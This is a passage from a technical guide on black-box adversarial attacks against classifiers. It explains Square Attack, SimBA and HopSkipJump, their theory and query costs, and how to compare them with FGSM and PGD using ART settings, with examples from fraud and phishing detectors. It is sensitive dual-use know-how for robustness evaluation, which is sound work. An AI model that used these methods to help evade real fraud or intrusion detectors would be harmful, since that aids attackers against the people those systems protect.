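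6. Query the model. If the loss is lower than the best so far, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the loss is negative or the query budget runs out.

If a two-class detector assigns probability p to the correct class, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so lowering the margin is the same as lowering p.

The only parameter the user sets in Square Attack, besides ε and the query budget, is the fraction of the image that the first squares cover. On an image 224 pixels wide, a fraction of 0.05 gives initial squares with sides of 50 pixels. The squares shrink during the run, so the attack makes coarse progress first and then refines it. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the fraction halves after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, which reduces the sides to 3 pixels. The schedule scales in proportion to the length of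 the run.

Each step is +2ε or −2ε, and the result is clipped to the budget, so every value in the square ends up at +ε or −ε, whatever it was before. For example, a value at +ε stays there if the draw is +2ε and moves to −ε if the draw is −2ε. Values outside the square keep their earlier setting, which was also +ε or −ε. The perturbation therefore stays at the edge of the budget throughout, except where a pixel reaches the end of its valid range.

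Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful L∞ perturbations usually have nearly every value at ±ε. For a two-class linear classifier, the worst-case perturbation has every value at ±ε, as derived for FGSM, but for other models this is only a tendency. The restriction reduces the search to the corners of the allowed box, but with d features there are still 2^d corners, or about 4.4 trillion for 42 features.

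Square Attack tests only changes at the edge of the box, so a successful run returns a change of size ε even if a much smaller one would have sufficed. The size of that change is therefore a poor estimate of the distance dᵢ. The attack can also fail at a large ε after succeeding at a small one, because it no longer tests the smaller changes that worked.

### The L2 version

Under an L2 constraint, all the pixels share one budget, so how much one square can change depends on the rest of the image. Square Attack therefore moves part of the perturbation from one place to another. At each iteration, it picks two square windows, sets the perturbation in one to zero, and uses the freed L2 norm in the other. It adds a new pattern with a random sign to the second window's existing perturbation and rescales the sum.

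If the changes in two separate windows of a greyscale image have L2 lengths of 0.3 and 0.4, setting one to zero allows a change of length 0.5 in the other without increasing the total length. Square Attack also uses any length that earlier clipping left unused. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the new perturbation has length exactly ε before clipping to the valid range.

The L2 version of Square Attack uses a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign that fade with distance, because harmful L2 changes tend to concentrate on a few pixels. The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of these patterns, with the whole grid scaled to an L2 norm of ε.

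### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges under certain conditions. The objective g must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. The random updates δ must average zero and satisfy, for a step size γ and positive constants C and C̃,

average of ‖δ‖₂² ≤ γ²C

average of |δ·v| ≥ γC̃‖v‖₂ for every direction v

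The upper condition limits the length of the updates. The lower one requires them to have some component along every direction, so that they partly line up with the gradient wherever it points. If T is the number of steps and each has size γ/√T, then

smallest expected gradient length so far ≤ (2 / (γC̃√T)) · (g(start) − expected g(end) + γ²CM/2)

If g cannot fall indefinitely, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

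The proof relies on the search rejecting every update that raises g. Smoothness implies that an update δ changes g by at most ∇g·δ + M‖δ‖₂²/2. Because the updates average zero, the positive and negative values of ∇g·δ balance. The expected drop at each step is therefore at least half the average of |∇g·δ|, minus M/2 times the average of ‖δ‖₂². If the gradient stayed large, these drops would add up to more than g can decrease.

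This theorem shows only that the search reaches a point where the objective is nearly flat. The classifier may still be correct at that point, and other points within the perturbation budget may have a much lower loss.

The actual square updates also fail the second condition. Suppose the gradient has entries of +1 and −1 arranged like a chessboard. A 2 × 2 square with a single sign always covers two entries of each kind, so δ·v is zero. If each value in the square gets its own random sign, both conditions hold. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this variant on an ImageNet classifier, and it needed an average of 153 queries, compared with 73 for squares with one sign per colour channel.

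Using one sign for a whole square works better on images than choosing a sign for each pixel independently, because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign. With one sign, the pixels' effects then add up, while with independent signs they mostly cancel out, like those of the random changes compared with FGSM earlier. For a 10 × 10 square with equal gradients, using one sign makes the combined effect about ten times larger.

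Three other assumptions of the theorem don't match a real run. It sets no perturbation budget, so the search can move anywhere in the space. Its steps shrink with the length of the run, whereas Square Attack always uses steps of ±2ε and shrinks only the area they cover. Its smoothness assumption excludes tree ensembles and networks with ReLU units, whose gradients jump. The theorem makes it plausible that an attacker can make progress from scores alone, but it does not guarantee that a given Square Attack curve is close to the ideal one.

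### SimBA step by step

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, a search that takes only a few lines of code. The attacker chooses a step size ε and an orthonormal set of directions (mutually perpendicular, each of length 1). The simplest set is the standard basis, in which each direction changes one feature. SimBA draws an unused direction q at random and queries the model at x + δ + εq, where x is the original input and δ is the change so far. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries −εq, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it discards q.

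Here is a short run with three features, ε = 0.2 and an initial probability of 0.80:

| Feature drawn | Probability with +0.2 | Probability with −0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | Keep −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.55 | Not tested | Keep +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Leave unchanged |

After five queries, plus one for the original input, the change is (0.2, 0, −0.2) and the probability is 0.55. The search has no directions left to try, so the attack would fail against a two-class detector. SimBA never tested −0.2 on feature 1, which might have worked better.

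*Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (2019) describes an optimiser closely related to SimBA. It always evaluates x, x + αs and x − αs for a random direction s and keeps the best of the three. Its convergence analysis, in which the number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of features, doesn't directly apply to SimBA, because SimBA accepts the first improvement and never draws a direction twice.

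Guo and colleagues report that SimBA uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. This is roughly the average to expect if both signs are equally likely to work, since half the updates would then take one query and half would take two. But a direction that works with neither sign also takes two queries.

How often that happens depends on the directions. For images, Guo and colleagues also tried low-frequency directions from the discrete cosine transform, which are smooth waves across the whole picture. On an ImageNet classifier, 98% of these directions lowered the correct class's probability with one sign or the other, compared with 73% of single-pixel directions. If only one sign works for each useful direction, and both signs are equally likely to work, the low-frequency version needs about 1.5 queries per accepted step and the pixel version about 2.2. The reported average may therefore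 be too low for the pixel version.

Guo and colleagues also found that the average drop in probability grew almost linearly with the step size, and concluded that SimBA is not overly sensitive to it. But the number of queries can be very sensitive to step size. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) tested a variant of SimBA that takes its directions from a substitute model. Raising the step size to 2 cut the variant's median number of queries against one ImageNet network from 117 to 15.

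### The √T·ε bound, and when ε is also an L∞ limit

Because SimBA's directions are orthonormal, the length of its perturbation is easy to bound. After T updates, the change is

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T, where each αₜ is ε, −ε or 0

Squaring the length of this sum produces terms αₜαₛ(qₜ·qₛ). They vanish when t and s differ, because the directions are perpendicular, and equal αₜ² when t and s are the same. So

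‖δ‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ Tε², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √T·ε

After T steps, the L2 norm of SimBA's perturbation is at most √T times the step size. It equals this bound if SimBA accepts every step and no feature reaches the end of its valid range. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same L2 limit. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues use, 625 accepted steps reach an L2 limit of 5.

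In general, SimBA's ε is a step size and doesn't limit the whole perturbation. It becomes an L∞ budget if SimBA uses the standard basis and visits each coordinate at most once. Each feature then ends at its original value or exactly ε away from it, so the largest change to any feature is ε. The number of accepted steps is the L0 size. With 42 features and ε = 0.2, a run without clipping gives:

| Accepted steps (L0) | 1 | 10 | 25 | 42 |
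|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The 1.30 in the last column is ε√d, the maximum for any change within this L∞ budget. An evaluator can compare such a run with FGSM, PGD or L∞ Square Attack at ε = 0.2, because they all stay inside the same box. This comparison doesn't work with cosine waves, because each wave changes many pixels by different amounts and several waves can add up at the same pixel.

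The attack must also enforce the limit explicitly if it visits a feature more than once, since two steps of +0.2 would move that feature by 0.4. Zaro runs coordinate SimBA for two passes over the 42 features and keeps every perturbation inside the L∞ budget.

### Steps that SimBA cannot undo

Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise SimBA for taking steps that are small in L2, which may require many queries, and for being unable to undo a bad step, since all later steps are perpendicular to it. They observed that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once its perturbations had used up the L2 budget. Each new step could only lengthen the perturbation, while the L2 version of Square Attack could still shift some of its perturbation to more useful places.

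The number of queries is a serious problem mainly for inputs with many features. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one pass over all of them could take about 301,000 queries, while a pass over 42 features takes at most 84. In the L∞ version on a feature vector, the steps aren't small either, because a single step changes a feature by the full amount the budget allows.

Whether permanent steps do harm depends on how the features interact. In a two-class linear classifier the features don't interact, so the sign of each weight determines the best direction for its feature. A single pass of coordinate SimBA then finds the exact L∞ worst case, as FGSM does, as long as the scores are precise enough to show every small change.

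When features interact, an early choice may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.80. Moving feature 1 to +ε lowers it to 0.70, and then moving feature 2 to +ε lowers it to 0.60. SimBA accepts both steps and has no features left to try. With feature 1 at −ε and feature 2 at +ε, the probability would have been 0.40 and the attack would have succeeded.

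A second pass solves this case because it can revisit feature 1 after feature 2 has moved. But suppose both features are at +ε, the attack succeeds only with both at −ε, and changing either one alone raises the probability. A search that changes one feature at a time would then leave both at +ε, however many passes it makes. Square Attack can still succeed if a block happens to cover both features and flips them together.

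SimBA can also keep searching after it reaches the L2 budget if its directions no longer have to be perpendicular. Lord and colleagues keep SimBA's test of plus and minus steps but project each result back onto the budget, which shortens the whole perturbation to make room for the new step.

### Square Attack when the columns have no neighbours

*FraudBench* (2026) uses Square Attack on tabular data, as its main black-box attack for comparing fraud detectors, including XGBoost. But the argument for square perturbations depends on how convolutional networks process images, and most models for tabular data work differently.

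A convolutional network applies each filter to every small patch of the image, say 3 × 3 pixels. The filter's output for a patch can change most when all nine pixels are changed. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the largest number of complete patches. With 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 patches of 3 × 3, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none.

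In tabular data, a "square" can only be a block of columns that happen to be adjacent. Each unit in the first layer of an ordinary dense network takes every column as input, and a decision tree selects its columns one split at a time. Neither treats adjacent columns specially, so the argument about patches does not apply.

Square Attack may therefore give different results for different column orders, although the model's robustness doesn't depend on the order. If an evaluator shuffles the columns and rewires the classifier to read them in the new order, the predictions, every dᵢ and the ideal robustness curve stay the same. FGSM's results don't change either, and those of PGD and coordinate SimBA change only through random variation. But Square Attack now tries different groups of features. A table with 42 columns has 39 blocks of four adjacent columns but 111,930 possible sets of four,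 and the column order determines which 39 sets the attack can flip in one step. The attack also flips the columns at either end less often, because an end column belongs to only one such block while a middle column belongs to four.

The order of the columns may happen to help Square Attack. Tables of network traffic often list related statistics side by side, such as the minimum, mean and maximum packet size, and the model's score may respond to them in similar ways. But using one sign for the whole block also makes the attack depend on how each feature was recorded, which can be arbitrary. If someone recorded "time remaining" instead of "time elapsed", the block's shared +ε would have the opposite effect on the same information.

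An evaluator can avoid both problems by drawing a random set of columns at each step and giving each column its own random sign. This is close to the variant that satisfies the theorem's condition on the updates. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) similarly adapted Square Attack to general vectors by changing a random subset of about a tenth of the coordinates in each update, but with new values drawn from a normal distribution instead of ±ε.

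On images, Square Attack needs more queries when the pixels it changes aren't adjacent. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random, with one sign per colour channel, the average rose from 73 queries to 339, though the attack still succeeded on every image. Changing random sets of features in a table wouldn't necessarily slow the attack as much, because most tabular models have no spatial structure for squares to exploit.

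Other work suggests that random search depends on updates that suit the input. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applied random search to an Android malware detector with 545,333 binary features. The attack kept a set of features to switch on, replaced part of the set at each step, and accepted the swap if the loss fell. It reached high success rates without treating any columns as neighbours. In a separate experiment, the attack could change only a frame two pixels wide around each image. Against one network, squares confined to the frame succeeded on 78% of images, while shapes designed for the frame succeeded on 90%. The second method also started differently and changed single colour channels late in the run, so the shapes may not account for the whole difference.

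*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls Square Attack's update rule a heuristic and proposes learning the distribution of updates instead. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that researchers had adapted only a few gradient-free image attacks to tabular data, and that it was unclear what makes such attacks effective under realistic constraints.

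Column order does matter for a model with one-dimensional convolutions, such as Zaro's 1D-CNN. Each filter takes neighbouring columns as input, so a block can cover a filter's entire input. The model is trained on one column order, so an evaluator who wants a different order has to train a new model.

### Short vectors and small query budgets

Column order also matters less as the blocks shrink, and they shrink quickly on a short vector. Rajhans and Khawarey attack a 48-feature phishing detector with 150 queries and an initial fraction of 0.5. If the code compresses the published schedule to 150 queries, the first blocks would cover up to half the columns, but by the third query they would cover only about three. From the thirtieth query on, each update would change a single column.

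At that point Square Attack is a coordinate search much like SimBA, except that it starts with random changes to all the features and can flip any of them back. When each update changes a single column, one sign per block is the same as one sign per value, so the theorem's condition on the updates holds. A real run still differs from the theorem's assumptions in the other ways.

Single-column updates can also waste queries. If a feature is already at +ε and the draw is +2ε, clipping leaves the input unchanged and the query repeats an earlier one. This happens half the time unless the feature's valid range clips it or the code redraws such updates. With 150 queries, wasting half of the late ones would leave about 60 useful flips for 48 features, or just over one per feature.

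The striped start may also work differently depending on how the code arranges the vector as an image. If the image is one pixel high, each feature gets its own random sign, but if it is one pixel wide, there is only one stripe, so every feature moves in the same direction.

Coordinate SimBA needs none of these adaptations. It draws one feature at a time in random order, so an evaluator can exclude features the attacker doesn't control by never drawing them. Its low-frequency version is as specific to images as Square Attack's squares, because a smooth wave across columns also depends on their order.

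### Flat scores and missed intervals in tree ensembles

Both attacks accept an update only if the loss falls, so they make no progress where the score is constant. If a single decision tree outputs only 0 or 1, every input on the correct side of its boundary gets the same score. SimBA then rejects every step that doesn't immediately change the label, and Square Attack keeps testing random flips around its starting point. An ensemble of many trees usually gives finer scores, because moving one feature across a split in a few trees can shift the total slightly.

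Even with informative scores, both attacks can miss a harmful value, as FGSM can, because they try only the two ends of a feature's range, +ε and −ε. If neither end helps, SimBA leaves the feature unchanged, even if a smaller change would have fooled the model. Zaro points out this weakness of SimBA and adds a search that tests values just above and below the trees' split thresholds. Running either attack at smaller budgets as well, and counting any successes at larger budgets too, may also catch such cases.

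## What HopSkipJump does with only the predicted label

HopSkipJump starts from a point that the model already misclassifies, often far from the original input, and moves it closer while keeping it misclassified. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) designed it in *HopSkipJumpAttack* for attackers who see only the predicted label. Most small changes to an input don't change the label, so such an attacker learns nothing from them. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, so HopSkipJump makes nearly all its queries there.

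### One iteration

Let x be the original input and x̃ the current misclassified point. Iteration t of the L2 version runs as follows:

1. Query the midpoint between x̃ and x. If the model misclassifies it, it replaces the far end of the line segment. Otherwise it replaces the near end. Repeat until the two ends are very close, and keep the misclassified end as xₜ.
2. Query B random points close to xₜ. From their labels, estimate the direction v that leads most directly away from the boundary into the misclassified region.
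3. Move from xₜ along v by a step of ξ = ‖xₜ − x‖₂/√t. If the model gives the new point its original label, halve ξ and try again.
4. Use the new point as x̃ in the next iteration.

A last binary search ends the run.

The distance to x shrinks even though step 3 moves the point further from the boundary. An example with two features shows why, with each point written as its displacement from x. Suppose the model errs whenever the first displacement exceeds 0.3, so the smallest change that causes an error is (0.3, 0). If the attack starts at (0.6, 0.8), the binary search leads to (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5 from x. With a perfect estimate of v, the step goes to (0.8, 0.4), and the next search comes back to (0.3, 0.15). The step enlarged only the first displacement, and the search then shrank both in proportion, so the second displacement, which does not help cause the error, fell from 0.4 to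 0.15.

| Binary search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the boundary | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.15) | (0.3, 0.084) | (0.3, 0.052) |
| L2 distance from x | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.311 | 0.305 |

Chen and colleagues compared several step-size rules on a CIFAR-10 network. Dividing the current distance by √t worked best, and constant step sizes did noticeably worse.

### A direction from labels alone

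Let S be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. S is positive where the attack succeeds, negative where it fails and zero on the boundary. The attacker never sees S, but each label reveals its sign. Let φ_b be 1 if the model misclassifies the probe xₜ + δu_b and −1 if it doesn't, where u_b is a random vector of length 1 and δ is the probe size. The basic estimate is

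ĝ = (1/B)(φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B)

Averaging the vectors φu approximates the direction of the gradient of S. Because S is zero on the boundary, S(xₜ + δu) ≈ δ∇S·u for small δ, so φ is 1 if u points to the same side as the gradient and −1 otherwise. Multiplying u by φ therefore flips the vectors that point away from the gradient. The components along the gradient then add up, while the perpendicular components are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel. The average doesn't recover the gradient's length, but the attack uses only its direction.

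If xₜ is slightly past the boundary, most probes get the same label. Suppose the model misclassifies 90 of 100 probes. The basic estimate is then close to a plain average of random vectors, which is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label φ̄:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1))[(φ₁ − φ̄)u₁ + … + (φ_B − φ̄)u_B]

If 90 of 100 probes return the label +1 and 10 return −1, the mean label φ̄ is 0.8. Subtracting it gives each common label a weight of 0.2 and each rare one a weight of −1.8. *HopSkipJumpAttack: A Query-Efficient Decision-Based Attack* proves that this subtraction reduces the variance of the gradient estimate once the expected label is further from zero than roughly 1/√B, where B is the number of probes. For 100 probes, that is a split of about 55 to 45.

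### How far to probe

Suppose the gradient of S changes by at most L times the distance moved. Chen and colleagues show that, for a point exactly on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖₂²)

A smaller δ improves this bound, but the binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. In d dimensions, a random step of length δ typically moves the point only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the remaining distance to the boundary is much larger than that, every probe gets the same label.

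The paper's rules balance these two errors. Let D be the distance between x̃ and x. For L2, the search stops when the segment has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its original length, and δ = D/d. With 42 features, the gap is at most D/272, and a probe typically moves (D/42)/√42, which is also D/272. The L∞ version measures D in L∞, keeps δ = D/d and stops the search at d^(−2) of the original length. In tests on CIFAR-10, making δ ten or a hundred times larger or smaller than proposed lowered the average cosine.

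Published code departs from these formulas. Holistic AI's implementation for tabular data, *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, follows the original HopSkipJump program instead of the paper. After the first iteration, it sets δ to 1% of the current distance, whatever the number of features. This is less than half the paper's δ for 42 features and about thirty times the paper's δ for a CIFAR-10 image.

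### Why many features make the estimate noisy

The bound above applies to the average of many estimates, while the attack has to act on a single one. After the sign correction, each probe contributes about 0.8/√d along the true direction, so B probes contribute 0.8B/√d. Their sideways parts don't cancel completely and leave a remainder of about √B. When B is much smaller than d, the cosine is therefore about 0.8√(B/d). Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, derive an expected cosine of c√(B/d) for mutually perpendicular probes, with c between 0.64 and 1. For independent probes and a locally flat boundary, the approximate cosines are:

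| Features | 20 probes | 100 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 83 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With a cosine of 0.02, only 2% of each step goes in the intended direction. The halving loop accepts a step in a bad direction as long as the new point is misclassified. The distance can therefore rise from one iteration to the next, so an evaluator should keep the smallest distance seen.

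Chen and colleagues use more probes in later iterations, with B = 100√t at iteration t. Li and colleagues instead draw the probes from a smaller space of smooth image patterns. If that space has a sixteenth of the dimensions and the gradient's projection onto it has half the gradient's length, the expected cosine doubles under their formula. For tabular data, an evaluator can reduce the number of dimensions by excluding features the attacker doesn't control, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts a mask for this purpose.

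### L2 and L∞

The L2 version steps along the normalised estimate, then returns along the straight line towards x, which shrinks every feature's displacement by the same factor. The L∞ version moves every feature by ξ in the direction of the estimate's sign, as FGSM does. To return, it clips each feature's displacement from x to a common limit, using the binary search to find the smallest limit at which the point is still misclassified.

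If the displacement is (0.5, 0.2, −0.1), reducing its largest entry to 0.3 gives (0.3, 0.12, −0.06) in the L2 version, which scales every entry by the same factor, and (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) in the L∞ version, which clips only the largest. Clipping leaves the smaller entries unchanged because reducing them wouldn't lower the L∞ distance. ART uses L2 unless the evaluator sets the norm to infinity.

### What the theory guarantees

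Chen and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised L2 attack that has the true gradient of S. They assume two classes, and that S is twice differentiable, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate within the starting distance of x and never gets close to zero on the boundary. Let r be the cosine of the angle between xₜ − x and the gradient at xₜ. If the step size is ‖xₜ − x‖₂ · t^(−q) with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, then for some constant c

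0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c · t^(q−1)

So r approaches 1, where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. In the two-feature example, r rises from 0.60 to 0.89, then 0.96, then 0.99.

The closest boundary point has this property, but other points can have it too, so the attack may converge to a distance well above dᵢ. The theorem also doesn't account for error in the estimated direction or cover the L∞ version, and it excludes q = 1/2, the step rule the algorithm uses.

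### Trees and random labels

Like Square Attack's theorem, this one excludes ReLU networks and tree ensembles, but HopSkipJump can still attack tree ensembles despite the jumps in their output. The labels of any classifier are piecewise constant, and the attack is designed for that. Suppose the nearby boundary of a tree ensemble is a single split at 0.50 on feature 1. Probes on opposite sides of the split get different labels, so the estimate points along feature 1, which is the correct direction. As Rajhans and Khawarey note, this avoids the failure of attacks that estimate gradients from tiny changes in the score. Near a corner where several splits meet, the estimate blends their directions and depends on δ.

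Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on MNIST with a random forest that first turned every pixel into 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a cut-off of 0.5, the median distance reached 3 after 3,000 queries. The attack works without a smooth S, although they concede that "gradient direction" would need a new definition here.

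Random labels are a bigger problem, because one misleading label can make the binary search discard the half that contains the boundary. Chen and colleagues found that convergence became unstable against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points near the input, and they had to stop the search earlier, at a threshold of 0.01. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs.

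### Poor starting points

Suppose a detector errs if one feature falls by 0.3 or rises by 0.9. If HopSkipJump starts on the upper side, its binary searches end on the upper boundary, and it converges to a distance of 0.9, three times the true minimum. More queries don't help unless a step happens to land on the lower side.

For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, Chen and colleagues blend the original image with increasing amounts of random noise until the model misclassifies it. For targeted attacks, which need a particular wrong label, they start from an arbitrary image of that class and warn that the attack may get stuck in a bad local minimum. On ImageNet, the median L2 distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. The starting point explains only part of this gap, since a targeted attack also has a harder goal.

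Random starts can be particularly poor for tabular data. Holistic AI's code draws up to 100 points, sampling every feature uniformly between the smallest and largest values in the whole table. If one standardised feature reaches 30 and the lowest value in the table is −5, every feature of the starting point can fall anywhere from −5 to 30, although most features rarely go beyond ±3. A detector may also label all these points malicious, in which case an attack on malicious traffic has no starting point.

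In that case the code returns the original input unchanged. An evaluator who measures only distances would record this failure as 0, the same value as for an input that the classifier already gets wrong, so the evaluator should check the label of every returned point. Supplying starting points, which ART permits, also helps. A real input that the model assigns to another class is a natural choice, and using several starts per input helps avoid the problem in the example above.

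### Counting the queries

Each iteration uses queries for the binary search, the B probes and at least one check of the step. The search needs few queries even in high dimensions, because each query halves the segment. Under the paper's L2 rule, it takes 9 queries for 42 features and 26 for an ImageNet image.

Rajhans and Khawarey ran 8 iterations with 20 probes each. For their 48-feature phishing data and an L∞ attack, Holistic AI's code would need at least:

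| Part of the run | Queries |
|---|---|
| Label of the original input | 1 |
| Finding a random start | 1 |
| First search towards the original | 10 |
| Eight binary searches, 13 each | 104 |
| Eight step checks | 8 |
| Probes, 20 per iteration | 160 |
| Total | 284 |

If the number of probes grows with √t, as in the original algorithm, the eight batches contain 20, 28, 34, 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56 probes, or 322 together. This raises the overall total to 446.

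At ART's defaults of 50 iterations and an initial batch of 100, the probes alone come to about 23,900, since their number grows roughly as 100 × (2/3)T^(3/2) over T iterations. ART's max_eval setting, 10,000 by default, limits the probes in each iteration, not the total number of queries. The instructions for Chen and colleagues' code, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, explain this for their equivalent setting and add that users must count the total themselves. The largest batch at ART's defaults has 707 probes, so the limit never applies. ART didn't count the queries either when amir1m asked about it in *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*. The reply suggested adding a counter to the function that calls the model.

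### A different curve for every query budget

Because HopSkipJump returns distances and has no ε setting, one run per input is enough for a robustness curve. Chen and colleagues attack only correctly classified images and convert the results with

robust accuracy at ε = clean accuracy × (1 − share of attacked inputs with distance at most ε)

Attacking inputs that the model already misclassifies would be misleading, because the untargeted attack in Holistic AI's code tries to change the predicted label even when it is wrong.

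The distances tend to shrink as the attack makes more queries, which moves the curve to the left. The median distance is the ε at which robust accuracy has fallen to half the clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues report these medians for untargeted L∞ attacks, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Dataset and model | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
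| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

The ImageNet model would look eight times as robust after 1,000 queries as after 20,000. The 20,000-query figure isn't final either, because the attack had not converged after 25,000. With an initial batch of 100, the first 1,000 queries cover only about five iterations. A HopSkipJump curve therefore shows how close an attacker can get with a given number of queries, and its caption should state that number. ART can resume an earlier attack, so an evaluator can save the distances at several points in one run and draw a curve for each point.

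The algorithm in the paper ends with a binary search, but Holistic AI's code returns the point reached by the last step, which may lie well past the boundary. That step can be as long as the current distance divided by the square root of the number of iterations, so the returned distance can be up to 14% too large after 50 iterations and 35% after 8. One more binary search removes this excess and takes about a dozen queries per input.

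## Putting the five attacks on one strength axis

FGSM, PGD and Square Attack take a perturbation budget, SimBA takes a step size, and HopSkipJump takes neither and returns a distance. Their curves can share an axis only if a given value means the same thing for all five. The most practical choice is the measured L∞ size of each attack's perturbation, because all five can work directly in L∞.

### The settings in ART

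pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest release of ART. The library's reference page, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, gives these settings and defaults:

| Attack | ART class | Strength | Norms | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FastGradientMethod | eps = 0.3 | L∞ (default), L1, L2 | One step |
| PGD | ProjectedGradientDescent | eps = 0.3, eps_step = 0.1 | L∞ (default), L1, L2 | max_iter = 100 |
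| Square Attack | SquareAttack | eps = 0.3 | L∞ (default), L1, L2 | max_iter = 100, nb_restarts = 1 |
| SimBA | SimBA | epsilon = 0.1 | No setting | max_iter = 3000 |
| HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | No setting | L2 (default), L∞ | max_iter = 50, init_eval = 100 |

(The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.)

Three of these defaults don't suit a shared L∞ axis. HopSkipJump uses L2. SimBA uses cosine waves (attack = "dct"), so its epsilon doesn't limit the change to any one feature. The single-feature version is attack = "px". PGD's step of 0.1 is twice as large as a budget of 0.05, so an evaluator has to change eps_step along with eps. PGD also starts from the original input unless num_random_init is at least 1.

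The max_iter setting counts different things in different attacks. For PGD it counts gradient steps, and for Square Attack random updates, at about one query each. A SimBA iteration takes one or two queries, while a HopSkipJump iteration takes hundreds. At the defaults, Square Attack therefore gets about 100 queries per input and HopSkipJump about 24,000, so a plot of their default curves would mostly compare query budgets. Torchattacks, another attack library, gives Square Attack 5,000 queries by default.

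ART's FGSM can also return distances. With `minimal=True`, it raises the budget in increments of `eps_step` until the prediction changes or the budget reaches `eps`. One run per input then gives the whole curve, but the default increment of 0.1 is too coarse for most purposes.

### One linear classifier under all five attacks

Take a two-class linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an input that it gets right with a margin of 0.7. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the L∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. All five attacks can find this distance:

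- FGSM at ε = 0.2 makes the change (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which lowers the margin by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.
- PGD with K steps of 2ε/K ends at the same point, because the gradient never changes.
- Square Attack searches the eight combinations of ±0.2. Only (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) brings the margin to zero, and an ideal search finds it.
- Coordinate SimBA with a step of 0.2 gets there in one pass.
- HopSkipJump in L∞ also converges to (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2).

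(At exactly 0.2 the margin is zero, so the label changes just beyond it.)

In L2, the closest boundary point is at (−0.267, 0.133, −0.067). It is 0.7 / √5.25 = 0.306 from the input, and the largest change to any single feature is 0.267. HopSkipJump at its default norm converges to this point. An evaluator who plots 0.306 on the L∞ axis makes the classifier look 53% more robust than it is. Plotting the largest change, 0.267, is legitimate because an attacker with that L∞ budget could make this change, but the result is still 33% too high.

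| How the evaluator runs and plots the attack | Budget at which the input seems to fall |
|---|---|
| Any of the five as described above, in L∞ | 0.200 |
| HopSkipJump in L2, plotted at its largest single change | 0.267 |
| HopSkipJump in L2, plotted at its L2 length | 0.306 |
| PGD with 10 steps of 0.01 at every ε | Never |
| Coordinate SimBA with two passes and no L∞ limit, plotted at its step size | 0.100 |

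The SimBA error makes the classifier look weaker than it is, because two passes can move each feature by twice the step size. This is one of the few ways a measured curve can drop below the ideal one.

The norm errors can grow with the number of features. For a linear classifier with 42 weights of equal magnitude, the L2 distance is 6.5 times the L∞ distance. With d features, the largest change to any one feature at the point closest in L2 can be up to (1 + √d)/2 times the L∞ distance, or 3.7 times for 42 features. So it's worth rerunning HopSkipJump in L∞ instead of converting old L2 results.

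Converting in the other direction has the same problem. The change (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) has an L2 length of 0.346, 13% more than the true L2 distance. On an L2 axis, FGSM, PGD and Square Attack would have to run in their L2 versions.

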